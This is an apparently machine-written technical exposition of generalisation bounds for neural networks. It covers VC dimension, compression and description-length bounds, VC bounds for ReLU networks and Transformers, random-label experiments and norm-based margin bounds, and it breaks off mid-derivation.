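# The VC bound and compression bounds for deep network generalisation

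## What a generalisation bound says and how parameter counting gives one

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The oldest such guarantee for neural networks uses the VC dimension, a measure of capacity named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. People usually approximate the VC dimension by counting the network's parameters, the numbers set during training. Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples, which makes the guarantee too weak to rule out any error rate, yet these networks still do well on new data. This mismatch led researchers to look for better bounds, but most of the ones they found are even weaker than the bound from parameter counting.

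One line of work did better by using compression. If a trained network has a much shorter description that is nearly as accurate, the length of that description can replace the parameter count. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) developed this idea for deep networks in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*.

### Errors, gaps and margins

Suppose a model learns to sort photographs into ten classes from m labelled examples. The theory assumes that these examples are independent and that new examples will come from the same distribution. The guarantee therefore does not cover a model trained on newspaper articles and then used on tweets.

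A classifier f gives each input x a score f(x)[j] for every class j, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Its training error is the fraction of the m training examples on which that answer is wrong. Its true error is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh example, which we can't compute exactly but can estimate well with a held-out test set. The generalisation gap, which Arora and colleagues call the generalisation error, is the true error minus the training error. The hypothesis class H is the set of all functions that the learning method could output. For a network with a fixed architecture, H contains every function that some setting of the weights computes.

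Many bounds for networks use a stricter count of mistakes on the training side. The margin on an example with correct class y is f(x)[y] minus the highest score of any other class. Arora and colleagues define the margin loss at level γ as

L_γ(f) = probability that f(x)[y] ≤ γ + max over j ≠ y of f(x)[j].

At γ = 0 the margin loss is the ordinary error. At γ = 1, a photograph of a cat with scores 4.0 for "cat" and 3.5 for "dog" counts as a mistake because the correct label leads by only 0.5. Because the margin loss counts such cases as well as ordinary errors, it is never lower than the training error on the training set. It is useful because a classifier with wide margins gives the same answers when its scores shift a little, so a simpler classifier with similar scores can replace it.

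### From one function to a whole class

Suppose someone wrote f down before looking at any training data. Each training example is then a coin flip that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the true error, and the training error is the average of m such flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how misleading that average can be:

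P(true error ≥ training error + ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the failure probability we accept, and solving for ε shows that the gap is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For m = 50,000 and δ = 1%, that is 0.0068, or about 0.7 percentage points. The same formula shows why test sets work. With 10,000 held-out images and the same δ, the true error exceeds the measured one by at most about 1.5 points. Arora and colleagues concede that held-out data easily settle the practical question, but they want the theory to identify a measurable property of trained networks that accounts for the result.

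But a trained network isn't fixed in advance. The training procedure picked it because it did well on the training examples, so its training error is no longer a fair estimate of its true error. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the extreme example of predicting from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an odd or an even day. There are 2m students, the training set holds m of them, and H contains every possible mapping from IDs to odd or even. Some mapping in H fits the training set perfectly. It can only guess for the students it has not seen, who make up at least half of the total, so its true error is at least 1/4.

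The repair is to demand that Hoeffding's guarantee hold for every function in H at once, so that it also holds for whichever one the training procedure picks. (This kind of guarantee is called uniform convergence.) For each function, the probability that the gap exceeds ε is at most e^(−2mε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, |H| · e^(−2mε²). That step is the union bound. Set the total equal to δ and solve again:

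gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Choosing among a million functions on 50,000 examples raises the bound on the gap from 0.7 points to about 1.4. In the birthday example |H| is 2^(2m), so the bound is at least √(ln 2), about 0.83, which is consistent with the true error of a quarter or more.

|H| is the number of hypotheses in the class, regardless of how complicated each one is. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the example of a class of a few very high-degree polynomials, which still has small capacity. Likewise, for a class of two enormous networks, both written down before the data arrived, ln |H| is only ln 2.

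### The same bound in bits

The union bound still holds when functions get unequal shares of δ. Each function h can get a share π(h)·δ, as long as the values π(h) are fixed before seeing the data and sum to at most 1. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/π(h)), which depends on h.

A code is a convenient way to set the shares. In a prefix-free code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a decoder always knows where a codeword ends. The Kraft–McMillan inequality states that the codeword lengths K(h) of such a code, in bits, satisfy Σ 2^(−K(h)) ≤ 1. That is exactly the condition on the shares, so π(h) = 2^(−K(h)) is a legitimate choice, and for a model whose description takes K bits

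gap ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

Requiring the code to be prefix-free adds few bits. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that any other code of length K can be converted into a prefix-free one of K + 2 log₂K + 1 bits, and that no conversion is needed if the length is known beforehand. A prior can also be read as a code. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) treats any prior P over models, which assigns each model a probability before the data arrive, as a code that uses log₂(1/P(h)) bits for the model h. A good code assigns short descriptions to the models that training is likely to find. The class may be infinite, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) uses the shortest program that outputs the model as the ideal description. The length of that program can't be computed in general,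 but the size of any compressed file of the model is an upper bound on it, up to a small overhead.

Parameter counting is the crudest code of this family. A computer stores each weight at a fixed precision, commonly 32 bits, so writing down the weights one after another describes a network with W parameters in 32W bits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats every network that anyone trains and deploys as a member of a finite class, to which the finite-class bound applies directly. The code is crude because it gives all 2^(32W) settings of the weights descriptions of the same length, so a network full of zeros and repeated values gets as long a description as one full of random noise.

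Suppose a network has 20 million parameters at 32 bits each and is trained on 50,000 images. Then K is 640 million bits and K ln 2 is about 444 million. Dividing by 2m = 100,000 gives roughly 4,440, and the square root is about 67. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the true error exceeds the training error by at most 67, which is uninformative because an error cannot exceed 1. Bringing this bound below 0.9 would take about 270 million training images.

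A bound like this is vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues call a bound vacuous if it is no better than random guessing, which is a sensible threshold. With ten balanced classes, a guesser is wrong 90% of the time, so an upper limit of 0.95 on the error is as useless as one of 67. With ten classes, 50,000 examples and zero training error, the bound falls below 0.9 only if K ln 2 is below 0.81 × 100,000, so the description length K must be below about 117,000 bits, or about 15 kilobytes. The example network's 20 million raw weights take up 80 megabytes, and 15 kilobytes would hold only about 3,650 of them.

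Zero training error allows a slightly better argument. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a function with true error ε gets all m training examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, and a union bound over these events limits the true error to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m. This shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m, which is a large improvement once the bound is already small. For the 20-million-parameter network it is almost 9,000, which is no help. When the bound is close to the error rate of random guessing, keeping the exact expression (1 − ε)^m gives a better result, raising the limit on K from 15 kilobytes to about 21. The new limit is 50,000 × log₂10 bits, the space needed to write out the labels of all the training images. A model with a longer description than that could simply be a list of the labels, and an argument based only on length can't exclude this.

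### When the parameters are real numbers

If the weights can be any real numbers, H is infinite and ln|H| is useless. VC theory gets around this by counting the different ways functions in H can label a sample, instead of counting the functions themselves. In a two-class problem with m fixed inputs, two functions that label every input identically have the same training error, so the data give no reason to choose one over the other. The data can therefore only distinguish between groups of functions that agree on the sample, and there are at most 2^m such groups, however large H is.

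The growth function Π_H(m) is the largest number of different labellings that functions in H produce on any m inputs. H shatters a set of inputs if it produces every possible labelling of it, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Finding one shattered set of size d shows that the dimension is at least d, but showing that it is no larger requires proving that no set of d + 1 points can be shattered. For example, classifiers that split the plane with a line through the origin can give two points in general position all four labellings, but can give three points at most six of the eight, so their VC dimension is 2. Lines that can miss the origin can shatter three points, and such linear classifiers on n input features have VC dimension n + 1.

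The true error is still a problem, since it depends on inputs outside the sample. The proof deals with this by imagining a second sample of m examples, a "ghost sample". If the true error is far above the training error, then the error on the ghost sample is probably also well above the training error. It is therefore enough to compare two finite samples, on which H shows at most Π_H(2m) behaviours, and the union bound runs over those. With the constants in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, the result is

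gap ≤ √(8 ln(2Π_H(2m)/δ) / m).

Sauer's lemma then brings in the VC dimension. Up to m = d the growth function may equal 2^m, but beyond that point it is at most (em/d)^d, a polynomial in m. Its logarithm is at most d ln(em/d), and this takes the place of ln|H|. He and Tao (2020), in *Recent advances in deep learning theory*, give the bound in the form

gap ≤ √(2d ln(em/d) / m) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

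This guarantee is reasonably good for small classes. For example, a linear classifier on ten features has d = 11, and with 50,000 examples and δ = 1% its gap is at most about 7 percentage points.

Once a network is big enough for H to shatter 2m points, the growth function reaches its maximum of 2^(2m), and the textbook's formula gives a bound of about 3.3, which is above 1, whether the network has a million parameters or a billion. The much larger figures that appear in comparisons come from putting d/m under a square root outside the range where the lemma improves on 2^(2m). They are best read as a measure of how far the network is from having a guarantee.

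VC dimension also differs from parameter count in principle. Zhao's example is the class of functions sgn(sin(ax)), which has a single real parameter a. For any number of suitably chosen points, a large enough value of a can match any labelling. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no sample size gives a guarantee that holds for every data distribution. But if a computer stores a in 32 bits, the class has at most 2³² members, and the finite-class bound on 50,000 examples is 1.6 percentage points.

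### Three quantities called the VC bound

When papers compare their results with "the VC bound" or "parameter counting", they may be using any of three quantities. The table gives all three for the example network, with W = 20 million, m = 50,000 and L = 20 layers.

| Baseline | Size | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw parameter count W | 20 million | √(W/m) = 20 |
| VC dimension, of order WL log W | about 6.7 billion | about 370 |
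| Bits per parameter times W | 640 million bits | 67 |

Only the last row comes from a theorem with all its constants included. The raw count is a rule of thumb that leaves out the number of bits per weight, the depth and all logarithms, and the sine example shows that the number of parameters alone does not guarantee generalisation. The middle row uses the growth rate of the VC dimension for networks of rectified linear units, with the unknown constant set to 1 and a natural logarithm. These units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

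Whether a compression bound improves on "the VC bound" can depend on which version of the VC bound is the baseline. Suppose someone compresses the example network to 100 million bits. The new bound is tighter than a VC bound based on the 640 million bits of raw weights, but looser than one based on the raw count of 20 million parameters. With only 50,000 images, the new bound is vacuous whichever baseline is used.

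When people call the VC bound hard to beat, they mean that other provable bounds are rarely smaller, not that it is close to the measured error. For example, Arora and colleagues trained a 19-layer image classifier, VGG-19, that correctly classified all 50,000 training images and 92.45% of the validation images. The gap between its training and validation accuracy was about 0.075, but the bound from counting its 20 million parameters at 32 bits each is almost 900 times as large.

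## What the VC dimension of a neural network is and why it cannot be lowered

One might hope that the bound for VGG-19 is so large only because of careless counting, and that a better proof would give the network a much smaller VC dimension. For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) there is almost nothing left to gain that way. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers lies between

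c · WL log(W/L) and C · WL log W,

where c and C are constants that do not depend on the network. The two expressions grow at the same rate unless L is almost as large as W, which does not happen in practice. The VC dimension concerns two-class problems, so the network here has a single output, and the sign of that output is the label.

### The upper bound: cutting up the space of weights

The proof of the upper bound treats the network as a function of its W weights, with the inputs held fixed. It takes m inputs and counts the different labellings the network can give them as the weights range over all real values. If the count is below 2^m, the network does not shatter those inputs.

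Labellings are hard to count for a ReLU network because each ReLU switches between two behaviours, so the output isn't a single formula in the weights. Bartlett and colleagues give a toy network with output w₃·max(0, w₁x) + w₄·max(0, w₂x). At x = 1, the signs of w₁ and w₂ determine which units are on and so divide the space of weights into four regions. In each region the output is a polynomial: 0, w₁w₃, w₂w₄ or w₁w₃ + w₂w₄. Counting labellings within a region therefore means counting the sign patterns of polynomials.

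A result of Hugh Warren from 1968 limits that number. If q polynomials have degree at most D and share v variables, with v ≤ q, their signs form at most

2(2eqD/v)^v

different patterns. This is far below the 2^q that one might fear, and the reason is easiest to see with few variables. With one variable, q straight-line functions each change sign once, so there are at most q + 1 patterns. With two variables, a hundred straight lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, while 2^100 is a number with 31 digits. The number of variables sits in the exponent, and the number of polynomials only in the base.

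The proof applies this lemma once per layer:

1. In the first layer, the number that enters a unit is a weighted sum of the input plus a constant, so it is linear in the weights. With k₁ units and m inputs there are k₁m such expressions. Warren's lemma limits how many on/off patterns they produce, and we cut the space of weights into one region per pattern.
2. Inside one of these regions, every first-layer output is either zero or linear in the weights. The second layer multiplies these outputs by its own weights, so what enters its units is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights of both layers. We apply the lemma again and cut each region into smaller ones.
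3. At layer i the degree is i, and the variables are all the weights in layers 1 to i. Call their number V_i.
4. After the last cut the output is a polynomial of degree at most L on each region, and one more use of the lemma counts its signs, which are the labels.

Multiplying over the layers bounds the number of labellings by the product, for i from 1 to L, of 2(2e·i·k_i·m/V_i)^(V_i). If the network shatters the m inputs, this product must be at least 2^m. This fails for large m, because the product grows only like m raised to the power V₁ + … + V_L. That sum is at most LW, and solving for m gives a VC dimension at most of order WL log W.

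The factor L appears because each weight is counted once for its own layer and once for every later layer, so a first-layer weight is counted L times and a last-layer weight only once. Bartlett and colleagues therefore replace L by an average depth, which is close to 1 if most weights are near the output and is (L + 1)/2 if they are evenly spread. Networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, avoid this repeated counting because the earlier weights no longer affect what enters the next layer once the on/off pattern is fixed. Their VC dimension is of order W log W at any depth. For sigmoid networks, whose units are smooth, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) lists a larger upper bound, which grows with the square of W.

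### The lower bound: storing labels in the digits of a weight

An upper bound does not rule out a much smaller VC dimension. To rule that out, one has to construct a network that shatters a set nearly as large as the bound. The construction uses a technique called bit extraction, which relies on the fact that a real number has many digits.

If three points need the labels 1, 0, 1, a single weight a can store them as its binary digits, a = 0.101 in binary, which is 0.625 in decimal. The first digit is 1 if the number is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Doubling the number and subtracting that digit moves the next digit into first place, so repeating these steps recovers all three labels.

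| Step | Number | At least 1/2? | Label | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | yes | 1 | 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | no | 0 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | yes | 1 | 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 |

The eight values 0, 1/8, 2/8, …, 7/8 produce all eight labellings of the three points. So one adjustable weight, together with a fixed part of the network that reads it, shatters three points, and a weight with ten binary digits shatters ten. Each reading step uses layers, so the network's depth limits how many digits it can read, which gives the factor L in the lower bound.

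The full construction stores N such numbers with B digits each, as N weights in the first layer. An input has two parts, each a list of zeros with a single 1. The 1 in the first part marks one of the N numbers, and the 1 in the second part marks one of the B digits. The first layer multiplies the first part by the stored weights, which leaves only the marked number. The later layers read off its digits, and the last ones select the digit that the second part marks. Any labelling of the N × B possible inputs can be produced by writing the labels into the digits, so the VC dimension is at least NB.

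An earlier version of this construction, from 1998, read one digit at a time and reached a VC dimension of order WL. Bartlett and colleagues gained the extra logarithmic factor by reading r digits at once. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and test in parallel which part contains the number, using five ReLUs and eleven parameters per test. Each block takes five layers and (11 + r)·2^r + 2r + 2 parameters, so a small r uses more layers per digit and a large r uses more parameters. With r equal to half of log₂(W/L), the number of digits B is proportional to L log(W/L), and most of the W weights remain free to store numbers.

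Bartlett and colleagues also showed that bit extraction can't improve on this by more than a constant factor. The last binary digit of a whole number between 0 and 2^B − 1 flips each time the number goes up by one, so the output of a network that reads this digit must cross 1/2 at least 2^B − 1 times. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of at most about (CW/L)^L straight pieces, where C is a constant, so B is at most of order L log(W/L).

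### What this means for 20 million parameters

With W = 20 million, L = 19 and a logarithm to base 2, WL log W is about 9 billion. (The earlier figure of 6.7 billion used 20 layers and a natural logarithm.) Bartlett and colleagues prove an upper bound with explicit constants, which gives at most about 14 billion for any ReLU network of this size, and about 5 billion for a fully connected one with its weights spread evenly over the layers. For a lower bound, bit extraction can use three blocks of 14 digits each. The blocks take up 1.2 million parameters, and the other 18.8 million each store 42 labels, so this network has a VC dimension of at least 790 million.

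So the largest VC dimension for a network of this size is between 0.8 and 14 billion. Even the lower figure is almost 16,000 times the number of training images, which is 50,000. The lower bound comes from a network that Bartlett and colleagues designed to prove it, so it does not apply to every architecture, and VGG-19 could have a smaller VC dimension.

Real computers store numbers with finitely many digits. A class must contain at least 2^d functions to shatter d points, so the networks that can be stored in 640 million bits have a VC dimension of at most 640 million. This bound is still 12,800 times the number of images.

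### Transformers

The same questions have recent answers for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A Transformer reads a sequence of T tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position in the sequence, an attention layer scores that position and all earlier ones, then averages information from them, weighted by the scores. The number of parameters does not depend on T, so one might expect the VC dimension not to depend on it either.

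Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, proved that the VC dimension of a Transformer can grow with the context length, but only logarithmically. Their result is for hard attention, in which a position attends only to the positions with the highest score. With W parameters, L layers and context length T, the VC dimension is at most of order LW log(TW), and some Transformers reach the order of LW log(TW/L). For a model with a billion parameters, lengthening the context from a thousand tokens to a million raises log(TW) by only a quarter.

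Yang and colleagues' upper bound extends the argument for ReLU networks. Hard attention also acts as a switch, since the sign of the difference between two scores determines which of two positions ranks higher. As with ReLU networks, fixing all the signs makes the output a polynomial. Each attention unit makes on the order of T³ comparisons per input sequence, but this count appears only in the base of Warren's formula, so T appears only inside the logarithm in the bound. For the lower bound, they adapted bit extraction. The context holds a table of all possible short labellings, one per position, and the weights store the position to look up. One lookup produces about log₂T labels, and each layer performs another lookup.

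A Transformer can also be trained on worked solutions, which include every intermediate step as well as the final answer. The obvious method is to pick a Transformer that reproduces every token of the solutions. If each solution has T′ tokens, this method needs a number of examples proportional to LW log((T + T′)W), up to small factors. In the worst case, no other method of learning from the same solutions needs substantially fewer examples.

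Transformers in practice use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight through an exponential function, so the polynomial argument does not apply. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, instead used a theorem from real geometry that covers exponentials. They showed that the VC dimension of a Transformer of fixed size grows no faster than T⁴, and that for some Transformers it grows at least in proportion to T. Nobody has closed the gap between these bounds. The exponent is 4 because there is one exponential for each of the roughly T² pairs of positions, and the theorem's bound involves the square of the number of exponentials.

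Dooley and colleagues derive from this a generalisation gap of at most about T²/√m, leaving out logarithms and a constant that depends on the size of the model. With T = 1,000 tokens, T² is a million, so the bound drops below 1 only when m exceeds about a trillion training sequences, even if the constant is only 1. Their results also limit bit extraction. A Transformer that receives a real number as its first input cannot output a digit of that number whose position grows faster than T⁴.

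### Why a bound on the class alone cannot be much smaller

Replacing the VC dimension with another property of the hypothesis class would not give a smaller guarantee either, because the VC dimension determines how many examples learning requires in the worst case.

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives the standard hard case. The distribution is over d + 1 points that the class shatters, with probability 1 − 4ε on one point and the remaining 4ε divided equally among the other d. Since the class shatters the points, any labelling of the d rare points is possible, and the labels on some of them reveal nothing about the others. Of m = d/(8ε) examples, on average 4εm = d/2 land on rare points, so at least half of the rare points never appear. A learner can only guess their labels, and on average gets half of them wrong. Those d/4 points have probability 4ε/d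 each, so the error is ε. With fewer examples the error is larger, whatever the learning method. For the bit-extraction network, whose VC dimension is 790 million, reaching 10% error on this distribution takes about a billion examples.

That paper's proof uses information theory and adds a term for the failure probability δ, so the number of examples needed is at least of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Steve Hanneke proved in 2016 that this many examples are also enough if some function in the class makes no errors, as *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) recounts. His learning method may output a function outside the class. Without the assumption of an error-free function, the number rises to order d/ε². Solving for ε gives a gap of order √(d/m), which is the classical VC bound without its logarithm, so a sharper proof can remove only the logarithm.

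The hard case looks nothing like photographs, but ruling it out takes more than a mild assumption about the data. Assuming that every input has a single correct label, as most photographs do, is not enough. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that with single correct labels, the number of examples needed grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε² if any two functions in the class disagree on only a limited number of inputs. But two neural networks with real-valued inputs can disagree on infinitely many. Without that limit, the 1/ε² stays, and there are classes of every VC dimension d that still need on the order of d/ε² examples.

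### Random labels

Another objection to the worst case is that the class includes absurd functions, such as those of the bit-extraction network, that ordinary training may never find. The set of functions that training does reach, sometimes called the effective capacity, could be much smaller than the whole class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training networks on random labels.

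They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". The new labels had no relation to the images. They then trained several standard networks with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, without adjusting its settings for the new labels. The table shows the results, with those for the same networks on the true labels in the last column. None of these runs used regularisation, meaning the usual measures against overfitting.

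| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

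The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. They also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% on test images. Adding two common regularisers, weight decay (which keeps weights small) and dropout (which randomly disables units during training), lowered the training accuracy only to 91.18%. The only exception Zhang and colleagues report is AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay.

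In the first row, the small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points on true labels and about 90 on random labels. The architecture, images and training algorithm are the same in both cases, so a bound computed from these alone has the same value for both. That value must be at least 0.9 to be correct for the random labels, which makes the bound vacuous for the true labels as well. This applies to bounds based on the VC dimension or on any other measure of effective capacity that ignores the labels.

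The experiment does not measure the VC dimension, which would require fitting every possible labelling of a set of points, because each run used only one random labelling. It is still strong evidence that training can reach more than a small share of the 10^50,000 possible labellings of the 50,000 training images, since otherwise a random one would almost certainly have been out of reach. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that the class is not simple "even in the effective sense". Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n weights has enough capacity in principle to fit any labelling of m different inputs with n features each. The network projects all the inputs onto a line, puts one kink of the function between each pair of neighbours, and adjusts the slopes one after another until every point has the right value. For these 50,000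 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

The experiments rule out any complexity measure that depends only on the class and on data-independent properties of the training algorithm. Bounds that use the labels or the trained weights can still differ between the two runs. Some readers took the experiments as the end of the whole approach. A 2026 forum post titled *The paper that killed deep learning theory* admits that its title exaggerates and argues for the narrower claim above.

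### What a smaller bound has to use

Taking the trained network into account is necessary but doesn't guarantee a tight bound. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) covers every estimate of the true error that is based on the class, the training examples and the learned function. If the class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 examples, every such estimate is off by about 1/8 or more in a large share of cases.

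An estimate of the true error based only on the learned function h and the training examples can be wrong because the same h and examples can arise in very different situations. Suppose the inputs are d points that the class shatters, all equally likely, and training sees half of them. In one situation, the learning method outputs h whenever h fits the examples, and h is the true function, so the true error is 0. In another, the method picks h at random from all the functions that fit the examples, so h is wrong on about half of the unseen points and the true error is about 1/4. The estimate is the same in both situations, so it is off by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

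Knowing the training algorithm helps in some cases, such as when the algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the same function. But Gastpar and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm learns some simple families of functions well from few examples, there are other data distributions on which nobody can reliably estimate its error from the training set. They recommend stating, with any bound, either the kind of data on which it should be tight or what the algorithm is unable to learn.

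They count some compression bounds, including the one by Arora and colleagues, among those the first theorem covers, though they say others may reasonably disagree. Even if they are right, such a bound can still be true and useful, because the theorem rules out only bounds that are close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution. A bound can still be small on the networks people train and loose elsewhere, which is all the later bounds attempt.

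To improve on the VC bound, a bound must therefore use something beyond the class: the data with their labels, the training algorithm, or the particular network that training produced. Norm-based bounds use the size of the trained weights, usually together with the margins on the training examples. Compression bounds use the length of a description of the trained network, which can differ greatly between the two runs of Zhang and colleagues. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes must encode them, so for nearly all such labellings no code fixed in advance can describe the network in much less than 166,000 bits. Real labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may have a much shorter description.

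## Why bounds based on weight norms come out larger than the parameter count

For linear classifiers, the size of the weights is a better guide to generalisation than their number. The generalisation gap depends on the length of the weight vector and on the margin, so a classifier with a million weights can generalise from a few thousand examples if it separates the classes widely enough. A bound for deep networks with the same property could explain why networks with more parameters than training examples generalise well. Several groups have proved norm-based bounds since 2002, but for the deep networks people train, most of these bounds are far larger than the parameter count.

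### Four bounds in one notation

Take a fully connected ReLU network with L weight matrices A₁, …, A_L and at most h units per layer, so that W is at most about Lh². Let B be the length of the longest input vector. Up to constants and logarithms, each bound has the form

true error ≤ training margin loss at γ + √(C/m),

where C takes the place that W has in parameter counting. C depends on the size of the matrices, which one can measure in several ways:

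- The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector.
- The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- The norm ‖A‖₂,₁ adds up, over all units, the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights.
- The norm ‖A‖₁,∞ is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any single unit.

For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), these are 4, 5, 7 and 4.

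Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson used the last of these norms in 2002, and Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro used the Frobenius norm in 2015. In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky brought in the spectral norm in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, as did Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*.

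| Bound | C, without logarithms |
|---|---|
| Bartlett and Mendelson | (B²/γ²) · c^L · ∏ ‖A_i‖₁,∞² |
| Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro | (B²/γ²) · c^L · ∏ ‖A_i‖_F² |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | (B²/γ²) · ∏ ‖A_i‖² · (Σ (‖A_i − M_i‖₂,₁ / ‖A_i‖)^(2/3))³ |
| Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro | (B²/γ²) · ∏ ‖A_i‖² · L²h · Σ ‖A_i‖_F² / ‖A_i‖² |

The products and sums run over the layers, and c is a constant above 1. In the top row, B is the largest single input feature instead of the input's length. The M_i are reference matrices fixed before training, such as zero or the initial weights.

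The bound in every row divides by the margin and multiplies by the norms. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows why both are needed. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 makes every score and every margin ten times larger but doesn't change the network's answers. A bound that used only the margin would shrink by a factor of 10, and repeating the multiplication would bring it as close to zero as one likes. With the norms in the numerator, the change cancels.

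The product of norms measures how much the network can amplify its input. The remaining factor in the two newer bounds measures how many directions each matrix acts on. The ratio ‖A‖_F²/‖A‖² is 1 for a matrix that acts on a single direction and h for a rotation, which scales all h directions equally.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro worked out when their bound could be smaller than the VC bound. They took the most favourable case, where B²∏‖A_i‖²/γ² is about 1, and assumed that all layers have similar norms. Their capacity term C is then about L³h times the ratio ‖A_i‖_F²/‖A_i‖², while the VC dimension is about L²h², so the ratio has to be well below h/L. With 1,000 units per layer and 19 layers, h/L is about 53. A square matrix of independent random numbers has a ratio of about 250, so training would have to make the ratio much smaller. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky is never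 worse than theirs apart from logarithms, but it contains the same product of spectral norms, which is the main problem in deep networks.

### How the product of norms gets into the bound

Suppose we change the matrix of layer i by a small matrix U. The signal that reaches this layer has length at most B‖A₁‖⋯‖A_(i−1)‖, because a ReLU never lengthens a vector. The change adds an error of at most ‖U‖ times that length, and every later layer can multiply the error by its own spectral norm. The scores therefore move by at most

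B · (‖A₁‖ ⋯ ‖A_L‖) · ‖U‖ / ‖A_i‖.

If every one of 19 layers has spectral norm 2, the product is 2¹⁹ = 524,288.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro use this in a PAC-Bayes bound, which holds for a randomised network and grows with the distance between the distribution of its weights and one fixed before training. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The noise must not move any score by more than γ/4, so that the noisy network's error remains a useful guide to the original's. Because the layers can amplify the noise by as much as ∏‖A_i‖, σ has to be proportional to γ/(B∏‖A_i‖). The distance is the sum of all squared weights divided by 2σ², so C contains the square of the product. With 19 layers of norm 2, the squared product is about 2.7 × 10¹¹.

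With m = 50,000 and a margin as large as B, the bound on the gap would be about 2,300 if every other factor were 1. In the formula of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, the last factor is at least L³ = 6,859 when the reference matrices are zero, which raises the bound to about 190,000. The bound from writing down 20 million weights at 32 bits each was 67. Real networks can be worse than this example, and Arora and colleagues calculated a norm-based C of about 10¹⁵ for VGG-19.

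An error grows by the full product of the layers' spectral norms only if it lies in the most strongly stretched direction of every layer, which ordinary rounding errors and noise don't do. But the bound covers all networks with the same norms, and in some of them these directions line up. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the scores of some function in a class can follow random plus and minus signs. For the class of networks whose spectral norms multiply to r, this complexity is at least proportional to r. A proof that bounds the Rademacher complexity using only the spectral norms therefore can't remove the product.

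### Why parameter counting has only the logarithm of the product

The same amplification affects parameter counting. If the weights are real numbers, one has to round them to get a finite class, and rounding errors grow through the layers like any other error. But each extra decimal digit makes the rounding error ten times smaller, so the number of digits needed per weight grows only logarithmically with the amplification.

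1. Fix a cap s_i on the spectral norm of each layer, and let P be the product of the caps. Take two networks f and g that respect the caps, and turn f into g by replacing one matrix at a time. If each pair of matrices differs by at most a fraction τ of the cap, each replacement moves the scores by at most BPτ, and all L replacements together by at most BLPτ.
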